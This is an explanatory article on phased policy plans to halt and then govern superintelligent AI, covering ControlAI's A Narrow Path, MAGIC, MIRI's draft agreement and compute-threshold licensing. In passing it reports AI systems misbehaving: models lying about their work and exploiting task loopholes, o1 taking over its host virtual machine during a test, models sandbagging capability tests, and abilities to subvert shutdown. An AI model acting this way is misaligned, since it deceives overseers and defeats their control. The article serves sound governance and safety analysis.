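# Phased plans to halt and then govern superintelligent AI

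## The plans, their authors and their shared premises

A phased plan for superintelligent AI is a policy proposal that has three steps in a fixed order. Governments first stop anyone from developing AI far more capable than people. They then build international institutions strong enough to maintain the halt. Development resumes only after that, under shared control. The fullest example is *A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in October 2024. Its stages are Phase 0 (Safety), Phase 1 (Stability) and Phase 2 (Flourishing), and ControlAI intends the halt that begins in Phase 0 to last at least 20 years.

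Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, defended the order of the phases in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. The order is based on a guess about speed. Superintelligence might arrive within three to fifteen years, and governments rarely build anything new that fast. An international agency that opens in year ten could easily be too late, so the halt can't wait for the agency. But a halt based only on national laws is fragile, because each country will suspect its rivals of continuing development. The institutions of Phase 1 are meant to address that suspicion.

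Development comes last because of the risks of building AI in competition. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, argued that more computing power and a direct connection to the internet make AI systems more capable and easier to sell, so a race favours unsafe systems. On this view, whoever eventually builds very powerful AI should do so without competitors.

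### What the plans would stop, and how they would measure it

Superintelligence here means AI substantially more capable than humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. The plans define it slightly differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines it as AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) requires only better-than-human performance in most or all domains. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI's campaign strategy, defines it more strictly, as systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined.

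These differences matter less because the restrictions start well below superintelligence. The 2023 draft treaty also bans artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, since such a system might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years.

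There is no standard measure of intelligence, so the plans mostly regulate compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, which can be counted. A training run is the long calculation that adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Running the finished model is called inference. The unit of compute for both is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and FLOP per second measures hardware speed.

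A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, such as a licence requirement or a ban. Several of the plans ban training above 10^24 FLOP. At full efficiency, which real training runs don't reach, a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, roughly the pace of Nvidia's H100, would need about 32 years to perform that many operations, and a thousand such chips would need twelve days. A threshold of this size therefore applies in practice to large clusters of chips and the people who own or rent them. It also requires verification, a way for parties to an agreement to check that the others comply, which here mostly means knowing where the chips are and what they are computing.

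### Who wrote them

A small, connected group wrote the 2023 papers and *A Narrow Path*. According to Conjecture's *Our Story*, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the company in March 2022 to work on controlling advanced AI. It grew out of EleutherAI, a community that had built and released some of the largest open-source language models of its day. Miotti co-wrote the MAGIC paper while at Conjecture and later founded ControlAI. ControlAI describes itself in *About Us* as a non-profit, registered in Britain and the United States, that drafts bills, briefs politicians and runs media campaigns. Leahy, Alfour and Miotti wrote *The Compendium*, a guide to the extinction risk, in October 2024, and Leahy now leads ControlAI's American work.

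MIRI took longer to reach the same conclusion. It is a research non-profit in Berkeley, founded in 2000, that spent most of its history on the technical problem of alignment, which means getting an AI system to have the goals its makers intend. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) dates MIRI's turn towards policy and public communication to mid-2023.

The other recurring organisation is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of its co-founders, wrote the essay *Keep the Future Human*. MAGIC and *A Narrow Path* share an author, so their agreement carries little weight. Agreement between ControlAI, MIRI and Aguirre carries somewhat more, though they all read and cite much the same literature.

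### From one laboratory to a ban

The MAGIC paper centres its proposal on an institution, a single, highly secure laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Hausenloy and colleagues left political feasibility aside, suggesting only that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national moratoria and turn these into a treaty.

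*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), written with that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain in mind, combines MAGIC with a worldwide compute cap. Below the cap, developers of powerful systems would have to present positive evidence of safety before going ahead. Much of the paper argues against the main alternative of the time, the voluntary "responsible scaling policies" under which AI companies test their own models for dangerous abilities. Miotti and Wasil object that these policies let a company continue until somebody shows that its model is dangerous, whereas a nuclear operator has to show in advance that a plant is safe. They also object that the company chooses what risk to accept and may drop its policy if it judges a competitor to be reckless.

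The same pair's draft treaty followed in November 2023 and reversed the emphasis. States would ban training above the threshold as soon as the treaty took effect, and promise to negotiate in good faith over an enforcement agency. *A Narrow Path* kept the ban at the start and added a first stage that each country can carry out through its own laws, without other countries' agreement. *The Direct Institutional Plan* turned that stage into a campaign by ControlAI for individual countries to legislate first and then build pressure for a treaty.

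Aguirre takes a different view of what to avoid in *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025). He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and sees the worst danger in systems that have all three. A system that lacks one of them can be very useful and still remain a tool. The Future of Life Institute uses the same scheme to sort AI systems into risk tiers. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than any human but is neither autonomous nor general, so it scores one out of three.

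The policies follow from that definition. In *How to not build AGI*, the essay's chapter on implementation, Aguirre (2025) proposes that governments require developers to count and report their compute, then cap the total compute that goes into any model's output (10^27 FLOP) and the speed at which a model runs (10^20 FLOP per second). Caps that loose would probably not prevent AGI by themselves, so Aguirre adds strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, meaning that their developers would pay for harm even if they were not careless. Developers could avoid this liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive, or that they can reliably control it. A self-driving car, for example, would stay under ordinary rules because it is autonomous but narrow. Licensing would come later because regulators take time to set up, while a change in liability law can take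 effect sooner.

In May 2025 Barnett and Scher of MIRI compared four futures: a coordinated halt, an American government project to win the race, the present light regulation, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They distinguished the halt from an "off switch", the technical and legal machinery that would let governments stop if they chose to. This distinction is politically useful because someone who doubts that a halt is needed can still want the ability to call one. They rated the risk of losing control as low only under a halt, though that is also the option they favour, and they listed "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks.

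The full draft agreement followed later that year. Its coalition, led by the United States and China, would restrict both large training runs and research into better AI algorithms.

Over these two years the shared laboratory gradually became less central to the plans. It was the whole point of MAGIC. *A Narrow Path* leaves it to the later phases, under the name GUARD, and MIRI's draft includes a globally monitored project as one of several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. More recently, Miotti wrote in an online forum that it is unclear whether the work after a ban should ever lead to superintelligence, and that a global ban must in any case come before any safe attempt.

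The documents also differ in kind. MAGIC is mainly a proposal for one institution. The 2023 treaty and MIRI's agreement contain draft legal text, and MIRI's has an appendix on reaching the full agreement in stages. *Keep the Future Human* is an argumentative essay that includes a policy programme. Only *A Narrow Path* is organised around phases. The MAGIC paper gives no detailed route to a moratorium, which is reasonable for a proposal of its scope, but *A Narrow Path* needs one because ControlAI presented it as a comprehensive plan.

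| Plan | What is halted | Who acts first | Institutions that follow | Who may develop afterwards | Stated duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, 2023 (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Training above about 10^24 FLOP outside MAGIC | The United States and a few other states | MAGIC, founded by treaty | MAGIC alone | None given |
| Draft treaty, 2023 (Miotti and Wasil) | Training above 10^24 FLOP; AGI and superintelligence at any scale | The states that ratify | An enforcement and research agency, still to be negotiated | Left open | Until the agency has compelling evidence of safety |
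| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Superintelligence and the routes to it | National governments, separately | An international oversight system | GUARD, a joint laboratory | At least 20 years |
| *Keep the Future Human*, 2025 (Aguirre) | AGI and superintelligence, through compute caps and liability | The United States and China, each deciding for itself | National regulators; an international agreement with verification | Left to a later global decision | None given |
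| MIRI's agreement, 2025 (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10^24 FLOP; research towards superintelligence | The United States and China, together | An executive council and a technical body | Possibly a globally monitored project | As long as necessary, potentially decades |

### What the plans take for granted

All of the plans assume that nobody can yet control a superintelligence. The argument is that developers use an automated process to set a model's billions or trillions of weights, instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and that nobody can read a goal from those weights or write one into them. Scher and colleagues point out that developers also fail at easier versions of the problem. Users can still talk models into answering requests that developers tried to block, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie about what they did.

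On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti also complained that developers know more compute gives a stronger model but don't know which abilities will appear at which size. This evidence shows that present methods are unreliable on weaker systems, but it doesn't prove that superintelligence would escape control. That conclusion is an extrapolation, as MIRI more or less admits when it declines to defend the claim in full.

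They also make a fallback argument that assumes much less. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be far more than societies accept from any other technology, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the responding AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. This argument is better for readers who doubt the stronger one, but anyone who accepts only the 10% has to weigh it against the downsides of a halt. MIRI's own list of these includes lost benefits from AI, the loss of America's technological lead and new openings for authoritarian abuse.

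Aguirre calls the kind of AI that companies are now pursuing inherently uncontrollable, and expects many of the dangers, including war and concentrated power, to remain even if alignment succeeds. Research can allow the halt to end if the problem is missing knowledge, but if the problem is inherent to this kind of AI, research may only confirm that the halt should stay.

The plans also assume that a single developer anywhere endangers everyone. An AI system that escaped human control would not stay inside the country that built it, and a ban in one country encourages developers to move to another. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause on its own would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between only the United States and China might gain a couple of years before someone else did. The plans therefore all end up global,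 and they are demanding because a treaty that covers 95% of the world's capacity may still fail. This assumption depends on the earlier one about control. If a developer could control its superintelligence, everyone else would still have reason to worry, but about that developer's power over them.

Finally, the plans treat compute as the easiest input to govern. Software can be copied at almost no cost and sent across borders undetected, whereas advanced chips are expensive physical objects made by a handful of companies, and the largest training runs need thousands of them in one place. The MAGIC paper quotes a 2023 estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips.

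Compute may not remain the easiest thing to govern, because algorithmic efficiency, the capability a given amount of compute yields, is improving. MIRI uses a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After five years at that rate, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10^26 at the start. Each plan's authors know this but respond differently. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold over time. MIRI would restrict research that improves efficiency, which is far more intrusive. Aguirre allows that compute may one day become largely irrelevant and that rules based on risk or capability would then have to replace the caps.

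The assumption about control draws the most serious disagreement. Critics dispute that people must solve the control problem before going further, though they mostly don't claim it is already solved. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) relies on AI systems to help oversee more powerful ones when human overseers alone would no longer be enough. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* accepts a slowdown but places it later, once AI can do competent safety work itself, because a pause then would yield more progress per year. That argument assumes the risk before then is fairly low.

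Scher and colleagues reply that early AGIs may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, and that AGIs strong enough to do so are more dangerous to build. The AGIs would also have to be trustworthy, or at least controllable, before anyone could rely on their work. Scher and colleagues concede that the approach might succeed with much more caution than the field now shows, but they still call it an irresponsible gamble.

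Neither side has the evidence to settle this. It is easier to check whether a plan would work if its premises were true. Even if nobody can control superintelligence, one developer is enough to cause disaster, and chips are the best available means of enforcement, someone still has to show that the steps, taken in this order, would lead where their authors say.

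## National bans and licences in the first phase

Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path* works through national laws and regulators, so it should be the easiest phase to start. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is also more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international restraint, though still fairly pessimistic about both. But Phase 0 achieves little unless the countries with the leading laboratories adopt it and their regulators can judge technical evidence about systems that even the developers understand poorly.

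The phase has four main rules. AI systems must not improve other AI systems. They must not be able to escape the environment in which their developer runs them. Developers must be able to say in advance what a system can't do. A licensing regime limits how generally intelligent systems become. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti explained that the 20-year target served as a test of the whole set. The authors had to ask whether the rules together would hold off superintelligence for that long, rather than settle for rules that each help a little. The bans on self-improvement and escape are there largely to protect the other rules, since a system that can do either may get around any other limit.

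ControlAI later condensed the rules into a short brief for legislators, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which has general, British and American versions.

### AI systems that improve AI systems

The ban applies only when one "found system" improves another. The plan introduces this term for systems that developers obtain through mathematical optimisation instead of writing their workings by hand. The language model behind ChatGPT is a found system, and a spreadsheet program isn't. A ban on every program that improves an AI system would be absurd, because ordinary software helps to build AI all the time. David Wood's blog dw2, which listed the plan's policy headings in November 2024, includes a further qualifier, "at machine speed". Miotti fears a chain of improvements that runs too fast for people to follow, carried out by systems that they don't understand to begin with.

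People may still improve AI systems themselves and use handwritten code to optimise other handwritten code. A laboratory may use AI to transcribe a meeting about its next model. Miotti also left AI-assisted chip design outside the rule, even though better chips speed up AI too. The clearest forbidden case is Miotti's example of GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5.

The podcast's host, Gus Docker, asked about an intermediate case, in which an OpenAI researcher gets code from a language model and uses it to improve the company's systems. Miotti didn't give a yes or no. He said companies should have protocols against full recursive self-improvement and teach their staff that it is dangerous, and courts would decide the edge cases. He acknowledged that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their current models to speed up the engineers who build the next ones. This kind of use was therefore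 already common in 2024, and a developer who wanted to obey the rule would not have known which uses it prohibited.

A reader of the forum post announcing *A Narrow Path* thought the rule should be dropped. The reader argued that it covers few dangers that the other three rules miss, or covers them badly, and that it would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. The reader thought a plan with the other three rules and more reactive policy would sacrifice fewer benefits. The authors replied that the definition of found systems limits the rule to a very small subset of AI activities and leaves most harmless software alone. The reader then asked whether nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, is a found system, in which case the rule would still be fairly onerous.

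The definition protects ordinary software companies but gives AI companies almost no relief, because nearly everything they build is a found system. The case for the plan is stronger on the other half of the objection. Another reader of the same post named algorithmic progress as the plan's main weakness, since monitoring large data centres doesn't easily stop it. If AI systems find much more efficient training methods, a developer can stay below every compute threshold and still build something dangerous. A rule against AI-driven research is meant to address that gap.

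Enforcement is harder. A regulator can count chips, but it can't tell from outside a building whether a person or a model wrote a piece of code. To find out, it would need inspections, access to internal records or employees willing to report their employer.

Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI system capable of improving itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, including its own successors, for much the same reasons that people do. He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most models assume and that regulators should concentrate on other risks. His argument applies most to a system that decides on its own whether to start improving itself. It is less reassuring about a laboratory where engineers set the goal and a model does the work, which is the first situation Phase 0 would have to address.

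ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a 2026 draft for the British Parliament, replaces the group's earlier definition, based on found systems, with one based on who makes the decisions. It would outlaw efforts to have AI systems carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, unless a person specified or approved these before each material stage.

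Under this test, a model could probably go on writing code for a design that an engineer had approved. That makes the rule less burdensome but also easier to satisfy on paper. A manager who signs off a long AI-written research plan every morning has arguably approved each stage. Elsewhere the bill discounts human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its definition of material autonomy has no such wording. The bill is broader than the 2024 rule in one respect, because it includes the design of specialised AI hardware.

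### Systems that can escape, and systems without known limits

The rule on escape covers both virtual and physical environments. Miotti's example came from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, which the company reported in September 2024. The model had to solve a computer-security puzzle that turned out to be broken. It gained control of the virtual machine that hosted the puzzle, started a new environment and solved the puzzle there. The model never left the server, and Miotti conceded that people dispute whether this counts as breaking out. Miotti thinks outside inspectors should settle such disputes because a company shouldn't judge its own model.

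The developer has to prove that it isn't deliberately building systems with this ability. If the ability appears anyway, the developer must remove or constrain it, and may not keep the system if it can do neither. Docker suggested that companies have their own reasons to prevent escapes. Miotti answered that companies also have every reason to avoid extinction but are still racing, and that a system with free access to everything is more useful in the short term.

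The version in ControlAI's brief covers more than escape. A regulator could also forbid a model's access to outside systems and networks, even when the developer has authorised it, if the regulator judges the degree or scope of that access to be unsafe by design. The rule would allow a model in a sealed research environment, but the regulator would decide whether to allow an assistant with wide access to the internet.

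The rule against "unbounded" AI is based on ordinary engineering. Engineers calculate the load a bridge can bear before anyone builds it, whereas AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, sometimes a year later. Miotti wants developers to be able to say before deployment what a system will and won't do. This is easy for a program trained only on cancer scans that can only output text about them. AlphaFold is more powerful, but its developer can still say with confidence that it will produce only protein structures.

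Setting bounds on a general-purpose model is much harder. Miotti thinks that developers could do it in principle but concedes that nobody has. The rule covers only capabilities that a government considers dangerous or illegal, such as help with biological weapons, and developers may choose their method of proof. A company might demonstrate, for example, that its model was trained on no chemistry and didn't derive any from the rest of its data. Proving that the model didn't derive any is the difficult part. ControlAI's own bill reflects this difficulty, since it would require precautions against harmless abilities that transfer to dangerous ones.

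ControlAI isn't consistent about what the proof must establish. Miotti talks about what a system is *able* to do, while the general version of the brief calls for a safety case, which it defines as a robust argument that the AI *won't use* the capabilities of concern. A developer can support the claim that a system lacks a capability by withholding data and tools. Current methods are much worse at supporting the claim that a system won't use a capability, which covers its behaviour in situations nobody has tested. A regulator could approve almost any model if it accepts weak arguments for that second claim, and might approve no general-purpose model if it insists on strong evidence.

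### Licences and the regulator

The brief would also ban superintelligence directly, defining it as AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. In practice, the plan relies mainly on three licences.

ControlAI would require a licence for training runs above 10^25 FLOP. The applicant must present a detailed plan to reduce risks, including procedures for shutting the system down if the risk becomes unacceptable. Several of the other plans ban training outright at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of that threshold, while ControlAI would let some runs above 10^25 go ahead.

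A compute licence applies to cloud providers and data centres that operate above 10^17 FLOP per second. Only about a hundred H100-class chips are needed to reach that threshold, so the licence would cover small commercial sites as well as large ones. Licence holders must track their hardware and verify their customers' identities, as banks do.

Developers who build a product on a licensed model need an application licence. If the product adds no significant capability, approval is automatic. ControlAI's American version also requires applicants to declare the product's intended purposes and economic sectors. This is meant to catch a company that builds a dangerous general-purpose model and seeks approval for a single narrow use.

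The bans on dangerous capabilities apply below these thresholds too. The regulator may respond to a breach by withdrawing a developer's licences, deleting its AI systems and pursuing criminal charges. The full plan also allows for dissolving a company and auctioning its assets in extreme cases. A board within the regulator, advised by a group of scientists, sets the thresholds and can order a shutdown.

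In Britain, ControlAI would turn the AI Security Institute, so far an advisory body, into this regulator. In the United States, it prefers an independent commission whose members serve staggered terms, with neither party holding more than a bare majority. Developers' fees could fund the commission, following the Food and Drug Administration's model. Fee funding seems an odd fit for Phase 0, because the agency's income would come from an industry it may have to shrink.

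Emergency shutdown also depends on cooperation, because the plan relies on the compute provider or the developer to switch a model off when called upon. A forum reader pointed out that they might hesitate because a shutdown would be costly for them, and suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue if it acted needlessly. The reader guessed that the plan's proposed controls inside the chips would eventually do this, and that the providers were a stopgap until then.

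In a June 2025 red-teaming exercise summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Gideon Daniel Giftson T raised different complaints: vague definitions, unfairness in the licensing framework and no planning for rare, extreme events. This was a hackathon entry, so it shouldn't carry much weight, but the complaint about definitions fits the problem with found systems.

A more basic problem with the compute threshold is that training compute is an imperfect proxy for ability, and developers can now get large gains by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. When Docker raised this, Miotti said that it challenges compute-based rules without invalidating them, and that the bans on capabilities exist for this reason. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) instead proposes applying regulation of the most advanced AI to any company whose yearly spending on AI research, or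 total compute, passes a certain amount, regardless of the size of any one model. A company couldn't escape such a rule by splitting its work into smaller runs, but the rule would miss a small group with an unusually efficient method, which ControlAI wants to catch.

### The test against remote workers

ControlAI proposes a second trigger to cover efficient small models. The regulator would give AI systems and remote workers the same tasks and compare the results. A system that outperforms the workers would be treated as having crossed a compute threshold, however little compute went into it.

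Miotti chose human performance because people can do AI research. A system as competent as a person across the board could do that research too, and much faster, so Miotti expects progress to accelerate sharply at that level. Remote work is a convenient sample because it is already done through a computer. Miotti contrasts the test with the usual benchmarks, which developers learn to beat and which mostly rank AI systems against one another. Governments would have to develop the measure with help from economists, and Miotti expects the first attempts to be poor. The model is the thermometer, which also developed slowly from crude comparisons of hot and cold.

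The test has a large disadvantage as a backstop because developers can run it only on a system that already exists, whereas they can estimate the compute of a training run before starting it. If a small run produced something very dangerous, the test would at best reveal this afterwards. The reviewer of the red-teaming project also mentioned sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A developer might arrange this to avoid the licence, and a capable enough model might do it unprompted.

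The test's result would also depend on the choice of workers and tasks. A system might beat most freelance programmers and still fail at managing a project over several months. Miotti doesn't settle whether a system would have to outperform workers on average or in every occupation. The test could trigger early if the average were enough, but requiring every occupation might delay it until long after AI could do AI research.

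### Capping the data centre

A limit on training runs is easy to break if the hardware for a larger run is already in place. Phase 0 therefore also caps the total computing power of each data centre. The cap is meant to lengthen the breakout time, the time a party that breaks the rules would need to complete a forbidden run. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb.

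The calculation is simple:

breakout time = forbidden FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a training run achieves. At 40% utilisation, a site capped at 10^17 FLOP per second would perform 4 × 10^16 useful operations per second. If the forbidden run takes 10^25 FLOP, the site would need 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about 7.9 years, to complete it.

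These numbers are illustrative. In ControlAI's brief 10^17 FLOP per second is the level at which a data centre needs a licence, which is not the same as a cap, and Miotti gave no figure for the cap on the podcast. The result changes a great deal with the figures:

| Cap on the site (FLOP per second) | Approximate number of H100-class chips | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
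| 10^17 | 100 | 7.9 years | 790 years |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10^19 | 10,000 | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 10^20 | 100,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months |

Miotti called the cap "a pretty high limit" and also expected a violator to need a number of years to finish a forbidden run. Both can be true only if the forbidden run is very large. To keep a run of 10^25 FLOP at least a year away, the cap would have to stay below about 8 × 10^17 FLOP per second, or roughly 800 chips. A government could allow bigger sites if it aimed to delay only runs of 10^27 FLOP, but a violator could then finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in weeks. That trade-off gets worse every year, because more efficient algorithms let a run of the same size produce a more capable model.

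The formula also assumes that the violator has one site and never expands it. Ten sites working together perfectly would cut 7.9 years to 9.5 months. Miotti replied that training across distant sites is inefficient, because the chips must constantly exchange data over slow links, and that a strong monitoring regime could catch the attempt. This is plausible for now, but it means the cap needs inspectors, since a long breakout time helps only if somebody notices the violation in time to respond.

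### Applying the rules in December 2026

When ControlAI published the plan in October 2024, Miotti said that "some amount" of AI-assisted AI development was going on. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a ban on AI systems improving AI systems would now stop them from working as they normally do. The looser reading, under which a model may not help *considerably* with its successor, would have nearly the same effect.

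Research is moving in the same direction as coding. *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes an open-ended project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an unsolved problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97% improvement in performance, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days. The comparison covers only two people and one problem, and it can't show when AI will take over the whole process. But the article also notes that each recent model release has moved more research tasks from people to AI, and it cites a simple forecast by the research organisation METR that AI will have automated over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032.

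The safety project shows a drawback of the rule that was easier to ignore in 2024. A model that finds a way to make another model safer has, on a natural reading, improved it. Phase 0 would then stop AI-assisted safety research along with everything else, including the research that Google DeepMind and other critics of an early halt rely on. ControlAI might accept that loss, since it doesn't trust current systems to do this research. But human researchers would then have to work out how to make AI controllable at human speed for most of the 20 years.

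The rule on unbounded AI would be at least as disruptive. No developer has met Miotti's standard for a general-purpose model, and the brief applies the rule to deployment as well as development. A regulator that applied the rule literally would have to withdraw the main commercial models from sale until their developers produced safety cases, which could take years. The regulator could accept weaker arguments for models already in use, but then the rule would do little. The rule on confinement raises a similar choice about AI agents that already work across the internet with their users' permission.

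Today's leading models might already meet the remote-worker test. Programming is a typical remote job, and AI now does most of it at the companies that know the technology best, so a test based mainly on programmers would probably put these models over the threshold. A cap on data centres strict enough to give a breakout time of years would force the largest AI companies to break up their sites or disable most of their chips. Those chips also run finished models for customers, and a cap on a site's total computing power would limit that use as well as training.

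Open-weight models pose a different problem because anyone can download their weights. The best of them trail the best closed models by only months. A regulator can order a company to delete its copy of a model, but it can't recall copies from private computers around the world. The application licence may not help, because it covers products built on a licensed model, and a model released before the law took effect may have no licence. Many users would also stay below the threshold for a compute licence.

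Miotti waits until Phase 1 to deal with the spread of powerful models, under non-proliferation. Waiting made more sense when open models were weaker. Miotti also warned that the further powerful AI spreads, the more surveillance a stable world will need. A government that started Phase 0 now would have to either tolerate the models already in circulation or police private computers, and Miotti hoped early action would avoid such policing.

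ControlAI's brief would let the regulator undo existing practice by revoking licences, deleting systems and ordering shutdowns. But no version of the brief has a timetable for existing models or for laboratories that depend on AI-written code, or any guidance on what to withdraw first. The British bill is more specific about timing but not much more helpful. It would take effect three months after becoming law, with no transitional clause. The government would have six months to set up a scheme that protects people who report accidental breaches, so the offences could exist for up to three months without that protection.

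The bill avoids part of the difficulty because it mostly targets new development. Existing models could stay in use unless they counted as superintelligence or the government issued an emergency direction against them. Laboratories could keep their coding assistants if people really approved each stage. The bill would most affect laboratories that already let AI choose and run experiments, which would have three months to stop. An American proposal focuses more on existing systems. According to the Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, a new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

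Others would try to slow automated research without banning it. Willison (2026) reproduces a suggestion by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard that the laboratory with the top model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else gets access to it. Howard, who doesn't want to slow self-improvement, argued that the frontier would then stand still by definition, but a close rival could use the top model to build a better one.

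IFP, an American think tank, proposes "pacing". Governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to shift staff and compute towards new applications of AI or towards making automated research safer. Companies could keep their present methods at least until they crossed a threshold, which makes pacing much easier to introduce in 2026 than Phase 0. But if automated research can accelerate as quickly as ControlAI fears, a government that sees a company cross a threshold may soon lose the ability to do anything about it.

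## The campaign for the first national bans

The Phase 0 rules have no effect until a legislature passes them. ControlAI is trying to get them passed through its Direct Institutional Plan. By September 2026, it had put a bill it drafted before the British Parliament. That same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an American bill with the same aim. Both bills would ban superintelligence domestically without waiting for other countries, but neither country's government wants its bill to pass.

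### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

ControlAI describes a two-step plan. The first step is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. These policies are an outline of the Phase 0 rules. The second step is to inform everyone involved in the democratic process and convince them to take a position on the policies, above all lawmakers, but also the executive branch, civil servants, journalists and civil society groups. Anyone can do this in their own country without joining ControlAI.

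The reasoning comes from Gabriel Alfour, the Conjecture co-founder who devised the plan. His *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) argues that most policymakers and most of the public have never heard of superintelligence, the extinction risk or what it would take to prevent either. Other AI policy groups act as if these people had heard the case and remained unpersuaded, so they worry about respectability and about what is acceptable to say. If Alfour is right, frank briefings should achieve more than careful positioning and should persuade many of the lawmakers who receive them.

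ControlAI's own figures fit that prediction. It started briefing lawmakers in November 2024, and in less than three months a British pilot won the public support of over 20 parliamentarians from several parties, more than one in three of those briefed. ControlAI reported that by the end of 2025 a team of fewer than 15 people had won more than 110 British supporters, with a success rate of about one in two. More than 30,000 people had used its online tools to send over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, a web page from April 2026 or later, puts the latest totals at more than 400 lawmakers briefed in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, with over 125 supporters in Britain and over 30 in Canada. It gives no count of American supporters.

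A success rate of one in two is high, but it covers only lawmakers who agreed to a meeting. Those who accept an invitation to discuss human extinction are probably more sympathetic than colleagues who ignore it. However, the rate rose as the campaign moved beyond its first contacts, and it would likely have fallen if ControlAI had merely found its natural allies early. Signing may also have become easier once a hundred colleagues had signed.

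*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the campaign with eight other British ones on recruitment rate, staffing and the advantages each had at launch. The comparison is a sensible way to judge recruitment, but it can't show whether the recruits will change the law. One of the eight, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, got roughly what it wanted, the Climate Change Act of 2008. But the government of the day introduced that law itself, so the campaign's supporters in Parliament only had to help change ministers' minds rather than defeat them.

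### What the signatures commit anyone to

British supporters of ControlAI have signed a statement that is much weaker than a promise to vote for a ban. According to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, the signatories warn that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and call on Britain to deliver on its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A member of Parliament who favours compulsory testing but opposes any ban could sign that in good conscience.

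The wording differs between countries, so the signature totals don't all measure the same thing. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for German lawmakers calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. It says Canada should negotiate this regime, so ControlAI presumably adapted it from the Canadian version. If so, the 30 or so Canadian signatures express support for a prohibition, while the much more numerous British signatures don't.

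A better measure of British support for a ban is the letter that more than 70 MPs and peers sent to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September 2026. As Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026), they asked Burnham to back the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. The signatories came from all the main parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They make up a little over half of the 125 who have endorsed binding regulation, though some of the others may not have had time to sign.

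Even the larger figure, ControlAI's 125 supporters, is far short of a majority in the House of Commons, where a bill needs up to 326 votes from the 650 members. Many of the 125 sit in the House of Lords, so they cannot vote in the Commons.

The signatures have had some effect on what Parliament discusses. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* credits the campaign with two Lords debates in January 2026 and a cross-party Commons amendment that March. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or the AI models they host to be shut down in a catastrophic emergency. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who later introduced the bill, argued for it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* notes that it could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. The amendment would not ban anything, and is close to the "off switch" that Barnett and Scher distinguished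 from a halt.

### The American bill

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and released it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of other advanced AI.

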